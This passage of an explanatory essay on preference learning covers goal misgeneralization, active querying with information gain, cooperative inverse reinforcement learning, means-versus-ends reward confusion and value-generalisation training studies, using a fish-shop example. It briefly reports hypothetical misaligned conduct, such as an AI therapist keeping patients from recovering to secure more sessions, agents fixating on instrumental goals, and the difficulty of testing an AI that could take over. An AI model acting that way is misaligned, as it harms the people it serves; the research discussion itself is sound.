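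*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises another doubt because many examples depend on very simple systems. It points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. Its argument is mainly about catastrophic behaviour, and the paper accepts that smaller misunderstandings may escape notice.

But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, first asked models only whether a stored preference applied to a request. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that did not apply. When it answered the same requests, its answers averaged 9.44 out of 10 for how heavily they used those preferences.

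Asking models to decide whether to apply a preference and then write an answer made their decisions worse in most cases. One smaller model went from rejecting 84% of unsuitable preferences to rejecting 19%. Jang and colleagues could still read the correct decision from the models' internal activity while the models prepared an answer. The models had become biased towards applying preferences, and subtracting one fixed number from their scores for "apply" reduced the problem. This suggests that the models, at least the fairly small open ones in the study, were able to make the correct decision but didn't use that ability.

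Other results are more consistent with a lack of ability. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, also asked directly whether a preference was relevant. People recognised an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while four models did so 6% to 38% of the time. On a translated version of the same benchmark, the models that Jang and colleagues tested without extended reasoning scored 74% to 81%. The two studies used different models, and Feng and colleagues offered three possible answers instead of two, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from ability.

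### From mazes to people

The games' designers had chosen the right goal themselves, so they could see immediately when an agent pursued something else. Nobody has a list of everything a real customer wants, so a real shopping agent could be wrong about many products without anyone noticing. The designers also decided which features would go together in training and when to separate them. Their experiments therefore show that agents can learn a wrong goal from correct signals, but not how often everyday purchases would mislead an agent in the same way.

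A reward in a game is also easier to interpret than a purchase. A coin is worth 10 points whether or not the agent notices it, but a purchase depends on what the customer knew, what they bought last week and what the shop had in stock. When Tien and colleagues added some human-like errors to their comparisons, for example by reversing one label in ten or giving less weight to the early part of each attempt, the robots behaved much worse. Real people's errors are less regular and may be harder for a learner to allow for.

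Game-playing agents usually begin with no knowledge of the world, while a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people eat. It may have learned that someone can love tinned sardines and dislike fresh ones, which would help it avoid the fish error. It may also have learned stereotypes about people who buy anchovies. Experiments with coloured shapes in mazes can't show which of these influences is stronger.

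Tests of language models come closer to everyday life, but most of their users are invented too. A language model wrote the situations in *PairPref*, for example. Feng and colleagues also examined 100 bad answers from a commercial assistant, which suggests that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. The sample included only bad answers, so it doesn't show how often an assistant misjudges what its user wants.

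## Signals that rule out wrong goals

The CoinRun agents improved once some of their training levels had the coin in an unusual place, because "reach the coin" and "run to the end" earned different scores only in those levels. A shopping agent also needs signals that distinguish between its remaining goals. Suppose again, as at the station kiosk, that the agent learns from a purchase only that the customer likes that product. After three purchases, the agent gives "tinned small fish" a probability of 0.22, "any small fish" 0.44 and "any fish" 0.33. Buying ten more tins of anchovies would not change these figures, but one truthful "no" to fresh sprats would rule out both "any small fish" and "any fish".

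The agent can ask for signals like this, or watch the customer choose from different shelves. The customer can also supply them deliberately.

### Asking the most informative question

In *active querying*, the agent picks each question for what the answer is likely to reveal. A common measure is *information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. If the remaining goals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is their entropy,

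H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + ...

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information gain of a question is

H(goal) − expected H(goal | answer).

The agent starts with 1.53 bits of uncertainty about which of three goals is right. If it asks about fresh sprats, it expects a "no" with probability 0.22, which would leave one goal and no uncertainty, and a "yes" with probability 0.78, which would leave the two broad goals and 0.99 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.77 bits, so asking would reduce uncertainty by 0.76 bits on average. The agent calculates this reduction for every question it could ask and picks the question with the largest one.

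| Question | Goals left after "yes" | Goals left after "no" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like tinned sprats? | All three | None | 0 bits |
| Do you like fresh sprats? | Any small fish, any fish | Tinned small fish | 0.76 bits |
| Do you like cod? | Any fish | Tinned small fish, any small fish | 0.92 bits |

The agent should therefore ask about cod first. By its own probabilities, starting with cod takes 1.67 questions on average and starting with sprats takes 1.78. This customer will say no to cod, so the agent will have to ask about sprats too. Starting with sprats would have taken only one question, but the agent doesn't know which customer it has.

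The best question also depends on what the agent will use the answer for. Suppose the tins have sold out, and the agent only has to decide whether to send fresh sprats instead. Asking about cod would now give it just 0.15 bits about what it needs to know. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning the whole reward function from learning enough to act well. An agent with the first aim may keep asking about options it already knows to avoid, while an agent with only the second can stop.

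### Questions people can answer

A question can look ideal to the agent and still be impossible to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. It could halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody can tell these speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that *volume removal*, an older rule for choosing questions, gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are all identical.

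Information gain avoids this problem, as a second way of writing it makes clear:

H(answer) − expected H(answer | goal).

The first term is how unsure the agent is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be about their answer, averaged over the goals they might have. A good question makes the first term high and the second low.

For example, the agent might ask, "Would you rather have tinned anchovies or fresh sprats?" Under either broad goal, the customer likes both equally and picks at random. With the Boltzmann model and β = 5, the agent gains only 0.17 bits from this question, compared with 0.76 from asking directly whether the customer likes sprats. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal", which would recover the difference if the customer used it reliably. They also subtract a penalty from each question's value and stop asking when no question's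 value exceeds its penalty.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared volume removal and information gain as rules for choosing questions, using both simulated users and real people. Each real participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning.

An agent can also learn little by asking wherever the person's choice is hardest to predict. The fish agent would keep offering anchovies or sardines, because the customer likes both and could pick either. Bajgar and colleagues show the same failure in a simulated grid with a "jail" square, where every action is equally useless. An agent using this rule asked for a demonstration from that square every time and learned nothing useful. With either of two rules based on information gain, the agent found the best behaviour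 within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on how many demonstrations an agent needs from an imperfect demonstrator. If the agent wants a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible total reward, the expected number is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h limits the agent's initial uncertainty about how good each action is. This is very cautious. Take the two-state cupboard from earlier, with β = 5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent wants a 90% chance of coming within 1 of the best total, the formula allows about 9,000 demonstrations. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, a variant that gave more weight to squares the agent would often visit had already found the best behaviour by the 50th query.

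### Where asking falls short

An agent can only ask about distinctions it already has. Suppose again that the shop's catalogue leaves out packaging, so that only "any small fish" and "any fish" remain. Both predict that the customer likes fresh sprats, so asking about them has an information gain of zero. The agent asks about cod instead, hears "no", becomes certain of "any small fish" and stops. Each step is correct given what the agent knows, but it never asks about fresh sprats, which would have exposed the mistake. Ten questions about untried products picked at random would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of the 20 unwanted small fish. It seems worth asking a few questions whose answers the agent thinks it already knows.

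Language-model assistants have a version of this limitation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the assistant several candidate preference profiles, each with a probability, and instructs it to propose one clarifying question. The prompt also includes profiles of known users to show which kinds of preference might matter. If none of these profiles mentions packaging, the assistant has little reason to ask about it.

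People's answers can also be wrong. If the customer answers incorrectly one time in ten, a "no" to fresh sprats raises the probability of "tinned small fish" from 0.22 to 0.72, and a second, independent "no" raises it to 0.96. An agent that treated every answer as certain would permanently reject the true goal after a single mistaken "yes".

Allowing for error is harder when the customer has never eaten the product, because they may have no settled preference to report. A commenter on the forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* distinguishes questions whose answer the person knows and the AI doesn't from questions with several valid answers, where the person creates a preference by picking one. A customer who has never tried smoked sprats may be guessing when they say "yes", or deciding to start liking them.

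Watching people find out what they like only partly solves this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the choices of someone still learning. If that person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. If a customer settles on tins after some experimenting, the observer learns that the customer likes tins best, but not whether sprats would be an acceptable substitute. The observer can learn more if the person's choices keep some Boltzmann-style randomness while their estimates improve.

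People won't answer many questions, either. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) note that a comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information, so learning a reward function can take thousands of comparisons. They limited the number to 60 in 12 simulated tasks, such as walking and twirling a pen. To calculate information gain for a neural network, an agent needs many plausible versions of the network. Zhou and Biyik made this practical by tracking uncertainty in only 200 directions rather than in every parameter.

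Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty and three rules for choosing questions. Information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five representations, while each of the other two rules did worse than random with at least one. But most of the answers were synthetic, and none of the methods fitted answers from crowds of real people well, which they attribute to people disagreeing with one another. They also say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models the size of today's large AI models.

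Other recent work extends active querying. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves beyond small grids to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Asking for demonstrations from informative starting points worked much better there than choosing them at random. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) deals with new users, and one of its measures rates a question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about everything the user has not been asked. In the shop, this measure would favour a question about fresh sprats if the agent believed that people who dislike them usually dislike fresh whitebait too.

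Language models are not good at this kind of questioning without training. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites findings that they ask poor questions in guessing games and lose track of what they have learned. The paper trains models to imitate a separate program that always asks the question with the highest information gain, but the skill did not transfer to a task left out of the training.

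### Watching the same person in different environments

An agent can also learn by watching the customer choose from a different shelf, such as the earlier one with only fresh sprats and a chicken dish. This can remove the experimental ambiguity that a single environment leaves.

For a learner that can design any environment, Amin and Singh give a method with two stages, which in the shop would work like this:

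1. The learner finds the customer's favourite and least favourite products by knockout. It puts the products in pairs, gives the customer a straight choice within each pair, and keeps the winners for the next round. The losers of a similar contest lead to the worst product.
2. For every other product, the learner offers a choice between having it for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the customer takes the gamble, the learner lowers the chance of the best product. If they refuse, it raises it. Each choice halves the range in which the product's worth can lie.

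Many of these contests can run side by side in one environment, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically. For 100 fish products and an error of 0.01, the learner needs about 7 environments to find the best product, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

This takes 884 choices in total, 99 for each of the two knockouts and 7 for the gambles on each of the other 98 products. Amin and Singh's bound is only on the number of environments, because they assume that the learner sees what the person would do in every state of each one. The person also has to want the same things throughout.

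Amin and Singh also tested a more limited learner, which could only move the walls of a maze. For each possible maze, it estimated the least it could learn there, whatever the person's true reward was, and then chose the maze where this minimum was greatest. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, on the scale where the best square was worth 10. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random still had an error of 0.97 and was no longer improving much. The learner that chose its mazes reached that level after 16.

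An agent can compare possible goals in imagined environments, without anyone having to alter a real one. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) uses this approach to teach a delivery robot which routes someone prefers. The robot draws possible reward functions from its current belief and keeps a varied selection. For each one, it works out the route it would take if that were the true reward. It then looks for the pair of routes whose comparison it expects to be most informative. The robot also changes the imagined map, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find a setting where the comparison reveals more.

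With 10 simulated users, this method took about 15 questions to find the true reward. The next-best method did not always find it, and took about 25 questions when it did. The fish agent could likewise work out what it would order under each remaining goal, notice that the orders differ most clearly when there are no tins, and ask the customer what they would want then. However, Tung and colleagues assume that the robot knows which features matter and that the true reward carries over to new maps.

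That last assumption may not hold for people. The forum post *Data for IRL* argues that values depend on context. For example, a discussion of nuclear disarmament may reveal how someone values safety but not how they would weigh it against freedom in a pandemic. A reader replied that context was a minor obstacle compared with people's poor planning and false beliefs. Context could still matter in the shop. If the customer buys tins for camping trips and fresh fish for home, choices from the two shelves reflect different preferences. The agent would have to record where the customer was going to eat, or it would try to fit one reward function to both.

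### Teaching on purpose

So far the customer has only answered questions or gone shopping. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the person an active partner. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot, with these parts:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for each player
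- the chance of each next state, given both players' actions
- a reward function with hidden parameters θ, which only the human knows
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor

In each round, both players act and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, equal to what the outcome is worth to the human, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies needs only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, not the full history of the game.

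In standard IRL, the human acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the human can do better by considering what a robot will infer. A human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong preference for them and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 in the first step but gains 4.1 in the second.

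The fish customer could similarly buy one pack of fresh sprats, which they expect to dislike, and give it one star. They would lose a supper, but if the agent would otherwise spread a year's 52 weekly orders over all 25 small fish, the rating would spare them about 42 unwanted deliveries.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deliberate teaching with ordinary expert demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot inferred a reward function with the maximum entropy method, then started again from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstrator simply maximised reward. A teacher chose the path τ that maximised

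φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises any difference between the path's features, φ(τ), and the average features the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. The number η sets how much the teacher cares about being understood.

In one example with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately after teaching than after expert demonstrations.

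The teacher in this experiment knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. That knowledge matters a great deal because agents can interpret the same signals differently. The fish customer might try to teach the agent by buying all five tins in turn. An agent that uses the size principle would become almost certain of "tinned small fish", but one that treats purchases only as "liked" would consider the broad goals just as likely as before. Buying the sprats could even backfire if the agent recorded the purchase and ignored the star rating.

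A second experiment varied how carefully the robot expected the human to act, and teaching worked best at an intermediate level. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from any path, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions would have led to the same path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people can't be programmed to follow an agreed strategy. Their results show that teaching can beat ordinary demonstrations when the human and robot understand each other, but they don't show that untrained customers would teach well.

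An agent needs evidence from varied tasks even when the human is trying to teach it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes place in a single environment, so different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour, and suggests combining it with multiple tasks. For example, a customer who is willing to teach still can't show what they think of sprats in a kiosk that sells only tins.

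### Whether any sample can be large enough

The value generalization problem grows with an agent's power, and de Font-Reaulx argues that no feasible amount of sampling can solve it for a very powerful agent. Such an agent can affect outcomes that have never happened, including new technologies and catastrophes, so nobody can have shown how they react to those outcomes.

Data from other people helps in some areas. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But this requires a lot of data, and there is none for unprecedented outcomes. Many preferences also depend on highly personal circumstances that have no close match in the population.

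An agent needs only enough signals to separate the goals it still considers possible, not a signal about every outcome. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of goals, so 20 well-chosen questions could distinguish about a million. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. If the shop expanded from 100 products to 100 million, all in the same three groups, questions about sprats and cod would still be enough.

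The reply depends on those groups. If the customer's taste in each product were independent of the others, 2⁹⁸ lists of likes would fit the purchases. Even 60 perfectly chosen questions would leave 2³⁸ lists, or about 270 billion, and finding the right one would take 98 questions, one for each untried product. De Font-Reaulx is therefore right that sampling alone isn't enough. The reply shows that a small sample can be enough once the agent has a correct idea of how preferences are related, but it doesn't explain where the agent gets that idea.

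The agent also needs a situation that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong ones and is safe to use. The forum post *What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that developers can't test how an AI behaves when it could actually take over, so they have to predict how its values will generalize. Similarly, nobody should stage a catastrophe to find out what people want in one. An agent could describe the catastrophe and ask, but people's answers are least reliable when they have no experience of the situation.

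## Inferring unseen preferences from a person's reasons

We know that people would hate a catastrophe without staging one or asking them about it, because it would destroy so much else that they care about. De Font-Reaulx wants artificial agents to make the same kind of inference. Because people value many things as means to other things, an agent that knows some of a person's values and beliefs could work out other values, including those about outcomes the person has never experienced.

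### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. An observer can infer this preference without having seen the cousin run away from a scorpion, because it follows from the belief that scorpions sting and from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as staying healthy.

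In another example, Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes a vaccination would help her avoid it. We can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get a flu shot. Conversely, if we see her getting the shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated and, in turn, that she doesn't want the flu.

An agent that records only how much Miriam values each outcome can't take that last step. It could store a number for being vaccinated and another for being free of flu, but not the fact that she wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes storing these links in a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes.

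### Calculating what a means is worth

An appendix to de Font-Reaulx's paper gives a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes, x₁, x₂ and so on, that it would affect. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of one of them:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)].

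The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. Since the chances of x and ¬x add up to 1, this simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)].

Impact is therefore how much the person cares about x, multiplied by how much *o* changes its probability.

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0. She thinks she has a 10% chance of catching it without the vaccine and a 4% chance with it. The impact is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If the sore arm is worth −1, vaccination is worth 5 to her in total. If an earlier infection had reduced her risk to 4%, and the vaccine could not reduce it further, the impact would be 0 and vaccination would be worth −1.

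Reinforcement learning usually calculates values with the *Bellman equation*, which adds a state's reward to the expected value of what follows. By this method, being vaccinated is worth −1 − 4 = −5 whether or not Miriam had the earlier infection. The two approaches still lead to the same choice, although De Font-Reaulx presents the unchanged value as a difference between them. Staying unvaccinated is worth −10 without the earlier infection and −4 with it, and subtracting these from −5 gives 5 and −1, as before.

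The new formula is better because it separates what Miriam wants from what she believes. If she reads that this year's vaccine will reduce her risk only to 9%, the agent can change that one number and find that the vaccination is now worth nothing to her. An agent that had stored only "vaccination: 5" would not learn this until she refused a vaccination.

Ordinary conditional probabilities can give the wrong impact. If nurses are more likely than other people both to get vaccinated and to catch flu from patients, vaccinated people might get flu as often as everyone else even though the vaccine works. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces *o* with do(o), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl for bringing an outcome about without changing its usual causes. In longer chains, an agent could also count the same effect twice. If Miriam hates the flu partly because she would miss work,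 the −100 already includes the missed work, so the agent should not list it as a separate effect of vaccination.

### Why the customer buys tins

Suppose the fish customer often gets home after the shops have shut, and buys tins because they keep in a cupboard. Supper on a late night is worth 2 more to them than going without, and a tin in the cupboard raises the chance of supper from 0.5 to 1. If they don't care about the taste, the tin is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. Fresh sprats that arrive on Monday will have gone off by Friday, so they leave the chance of supper at 0.5 and are worth 0. These are the customer's true values for both products, and the agent has calculated them without any signal about sprats.

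The agent also needs to know whether the customer has a freezer. Frozen whitebait would keep just as well in one, so this reason narrows the choice to the five tins only if the customer doesn't have a freezer.

The customer might instead buy the tins for the oil in the fish, which they think is good for their heart. They would then want fresh sprats, which are oily too. Suppose that 12 of the 20 other small fish products are oily enough, along with 15 of the 75 bigger ones, such as salmon.

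| What the agent thinks the customer wants | Tinned small fish | Other small fish | Bigger fish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any small fish, for no known reason | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Fish that keeps in a cupboard | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Oily fish | 5 | 12 | 15 | 32 |

The cupboard reason narrows the agent's goal to exactly the right products. The oil reason removes eight of the small fish but adds 15 bigger ones. Both reasons rule out "any small fish" as the goal, but knowing the reason doesn't always shorten the list.

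But nobody has told the agent the reason, and the three purchases fit both reasons. If the agent starts by thinking them equally likely, and learns from a purchase only that the customer likes the product, it still gives fresh sprats a probability of 0.5. It has the same problem as before, but now it must choose between reasons instead of lists of products.

A person's reason for buying one thing also affects what else they buy, so an agent can use other purchases to infer the reason. Suppose that three in four people who stock up for late nights buy long-life milk, compared with one in four of those who want fish oil. If this customer buys some, the probability that they are stocking up rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they also buy dried beans, and each group buys beans at the same rate as milk and independently of it, the probability rises to 0.9. The chance that they want fresh sprats has then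 fallen to 0.1, even though neither new purchase was fish.

Like the agent whose catalogue left out packaging, this one can't infer a reason it hasn't considered. If the customer just hates cooking, smoked sprats would do as well as tinned ones, but the agent would still treat the milk and beans as evidence for the cupboard explanation.

### When an agent mistakes a means for an end

An agent that sees what someone chooses but not why may pursue the choice for its own sake. If it concluded that Miriam values vaccination in itself at 5, it would book her another shot every week. By de Font-Reaulx's formula, a second shot that did nothing more to prevent flu would be worth −1 to her.

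Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go in an environment with three states:

- a *common state*, with a reward of 0
- an *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1
- a *terminal goal*, with a large reward, M

At each step, the agent can move or stay. From the common state, a move to the instrumental goal succeeds with only a small probability, ε. From the instrumental goal, a move always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step. The agent achieves this by always moving, which earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). Its worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1.

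If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves needs 102 steps on average for each visit to the terminal goal and earns (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent has learned the right rewards except at the instrumental goal, which it thinks is worth 5. Always moving then appears to earn (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and the human gets the worst possible result.

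Marklund and colleagues measure this confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of units or starting point, the learned reward is

(1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward and V\* is each state's long-run value under the best policy. The instrumental goal has a high V\* because it is one step from the terminal goal. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent gets stuck once β is slightly above 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that the confusion can be as slight as we like. For any fixed β above 0, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

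They also prove that a common way of learning rewards can cause complete confusion. When people choose between two possible steps from the same state, they consider both the immediate rewards and where each step leads, but the agent assumes that they compare only the immediate rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so β is 1. The agent misreads truthful choices, as it did when Ben picked up the wrong can.

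Rewarding progress is so harmful here because the agent receives the confused reward again for every step it spends at the instrumental goal. Potential shaping also rewards progress, but does so safely because an agent gains nothing from it by standing still.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when people can only rarely reach the states they want, but an agent can keep returning to a state that is just a step along the way. In their example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might keep persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never go further, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

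The theorems cover only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say real learned rewards probably won't be an exact mixture of r and V\*. The pattern could still appear in the fish shop. The customer only occasionally needs a late supper, but the agent can order tins every week. If it treated a full cupboard as the goal, it could keep buying tins long after the customer had enough.

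### Tastes without reasons, and reasons based on mistakes

A person's reasons have to end in some value that they can't explain further. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. The formula represents such basic values as r(o), but it doesn't predict r for a new outcome.

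Many tastes in food may have no further reason behind them. If the customer likes the flavour of tinned sardines and dislikes that of fresh sprats, there may be nothing more to explain. The value of sprats is then just r(sprats), the number the agent was missing. De Font-Reaulx's method therefore seems more useful for inferring preferences about scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten things that almost everyone values, than preferences about food.

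People can also be wrong about what their actions will achieve. If Miriam believed the vaccine did nothing, being vaccinated would be worth −1 by her own probabilities but 5 by the correct ones. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. An agent should use the smoker's beliefs to predict what they will do, but what it should do for them is an ethical question that the formula can't answer.

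John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who judged de Font-Reaulx's 2023 contest entry, said the idea was interesting and new to him, but found little technical development in it. He thought a structured record of means and ends could improve on a plain list of preferences, much as a Bayesian network improves on a plain list of probabilities. A reader pointed out that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already tried to develop a similar formalism.

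Wentworth's criticism still seems fair. The 2025 paper gives a formula, but no experiment and no algorithm for learning the network from behaviour. The formula is easy to calculate once someone has supplied the outcomes, the links between them and the person's beliefs, but an agent that has seen only three purchases has to infer all of these itself.

### How well people predict one another

De Font-Reaulx's main evidence that values are predictable is that people predict one another's values all the time, even those of near strangers. Several studies have measured how accurate these predictions are.

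In *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010), 58 couples rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly uncommon items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't just remember what their partner thought of them. People expected to get 61.7% of their predictions exactly right, but they got 40.2% right overall and 45.8% for food. Random guessing would have scored 25%. But partners gave the same rating to 34.5% of the items, so people would have done almost as well by repeating their own ratings.

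Preferences for familiar foods are easier to predict. In *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018) studied 2,854 people in Germany, whose predictions of their partners' preferences were off by an average of 1.06 points on a seven-point scale. They were more accurate about strong preferences, tastes the couple shared and tastes that most people have, and less accurate about unusual ones. Another 30 years together reduced the average error by only about 0.15 points. Even a long-term partner may therefore fail to predict that someone who loves tinned sardines dislikes fresh sprats.

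Medical studies test predictions about situations that people have never experienced. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 of these studies, in which 2,595 patients said which treatments they would want in various scenarios. Each patient's surrogate, a person who might have to decide for them, separately predicted their answers. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health, but only 58% when it involved dementia. They did worst when the patient's situation would change most, which is also when an agent would most need to predict unseen values.

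People can also predict each other's choices accurately without knowing much about each other. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the patients' answers. However, 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could have done slightly better by always predicting that the patient would want it.

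Hearing someone's reasons may help in predicting what they would want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs, led by Matheis-Kraft, in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values predicted more accurately. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not significantly improve predictions. Perhaps it helps more to know what someone values than which treatments they say they want, but one small study isn't enough to show this.

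These results support part of de Font-Reaulx's argument. People are good at predicting values that nearly everyone shares, which probably include not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, but they are much worse at predicting how one person's values differ from another's. An agent could do better than a spouse if it had more information about the person's reasons, but human performance doesn't show that it would.

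### Training a model to generalise values

De Font-Reaulx's formula works with outcomes the agent can already describe. An agent in a new situation may also have to change its descriptions. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues for developing this ability explicitly rather than hoping it will appear as models improve.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, points out that an AI will have to make decisions in situations no human has faced. If it extends a factual concept badly, its predictions will fail and it can correct or drop the concept, as scientists dropped the idea of a vital force. Observation doesn't correct values this way. An AI told to prevent suffering mustn't drop "suffering" because the concept has become awkward, but has to work out what it covers in the new situation. Armstrong also distinguishes knowing what people would want from acting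 on it. A shopping agent whose goal was a fixed score for small fish might predict perfectly that the customer would hate fresh sprats and still order them. Armstrong thinks an explicit method for extending concepts could be built into the AI's goals from the start.

Armstrong accepts that the same method would probably make AI systems more capable in general, so he wants to develop it while they are still fairly weak. One reader replied that language models may not need the method, because they learn from so much human writing that their values should extend about as far as people's own and become uncertain where people would. The reader added that later training could spoil this. The reply is plausible for values that people often write about, but the assistants described earlier had also learned from human writing, and they still applied remembered preferences where they didn't belong.

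Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether teaching a model the reasons behind some preferences changes how it extends them. They first trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The same examples led to different values because the models had learned different reasons for them.

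However, the effect is not reliable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models and both explanations. In six of the 12 cases, the documents and the cheese examples together clearly changed the model's values by more than the sum of their separate effects, and in one more case they did so marginally. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them, so those views did not depend on the models connecting the two.

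In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught a model that dispatchers of trading ships choose crews by a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples (2%) favoured a cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The model could still explain the charter, and its answers expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

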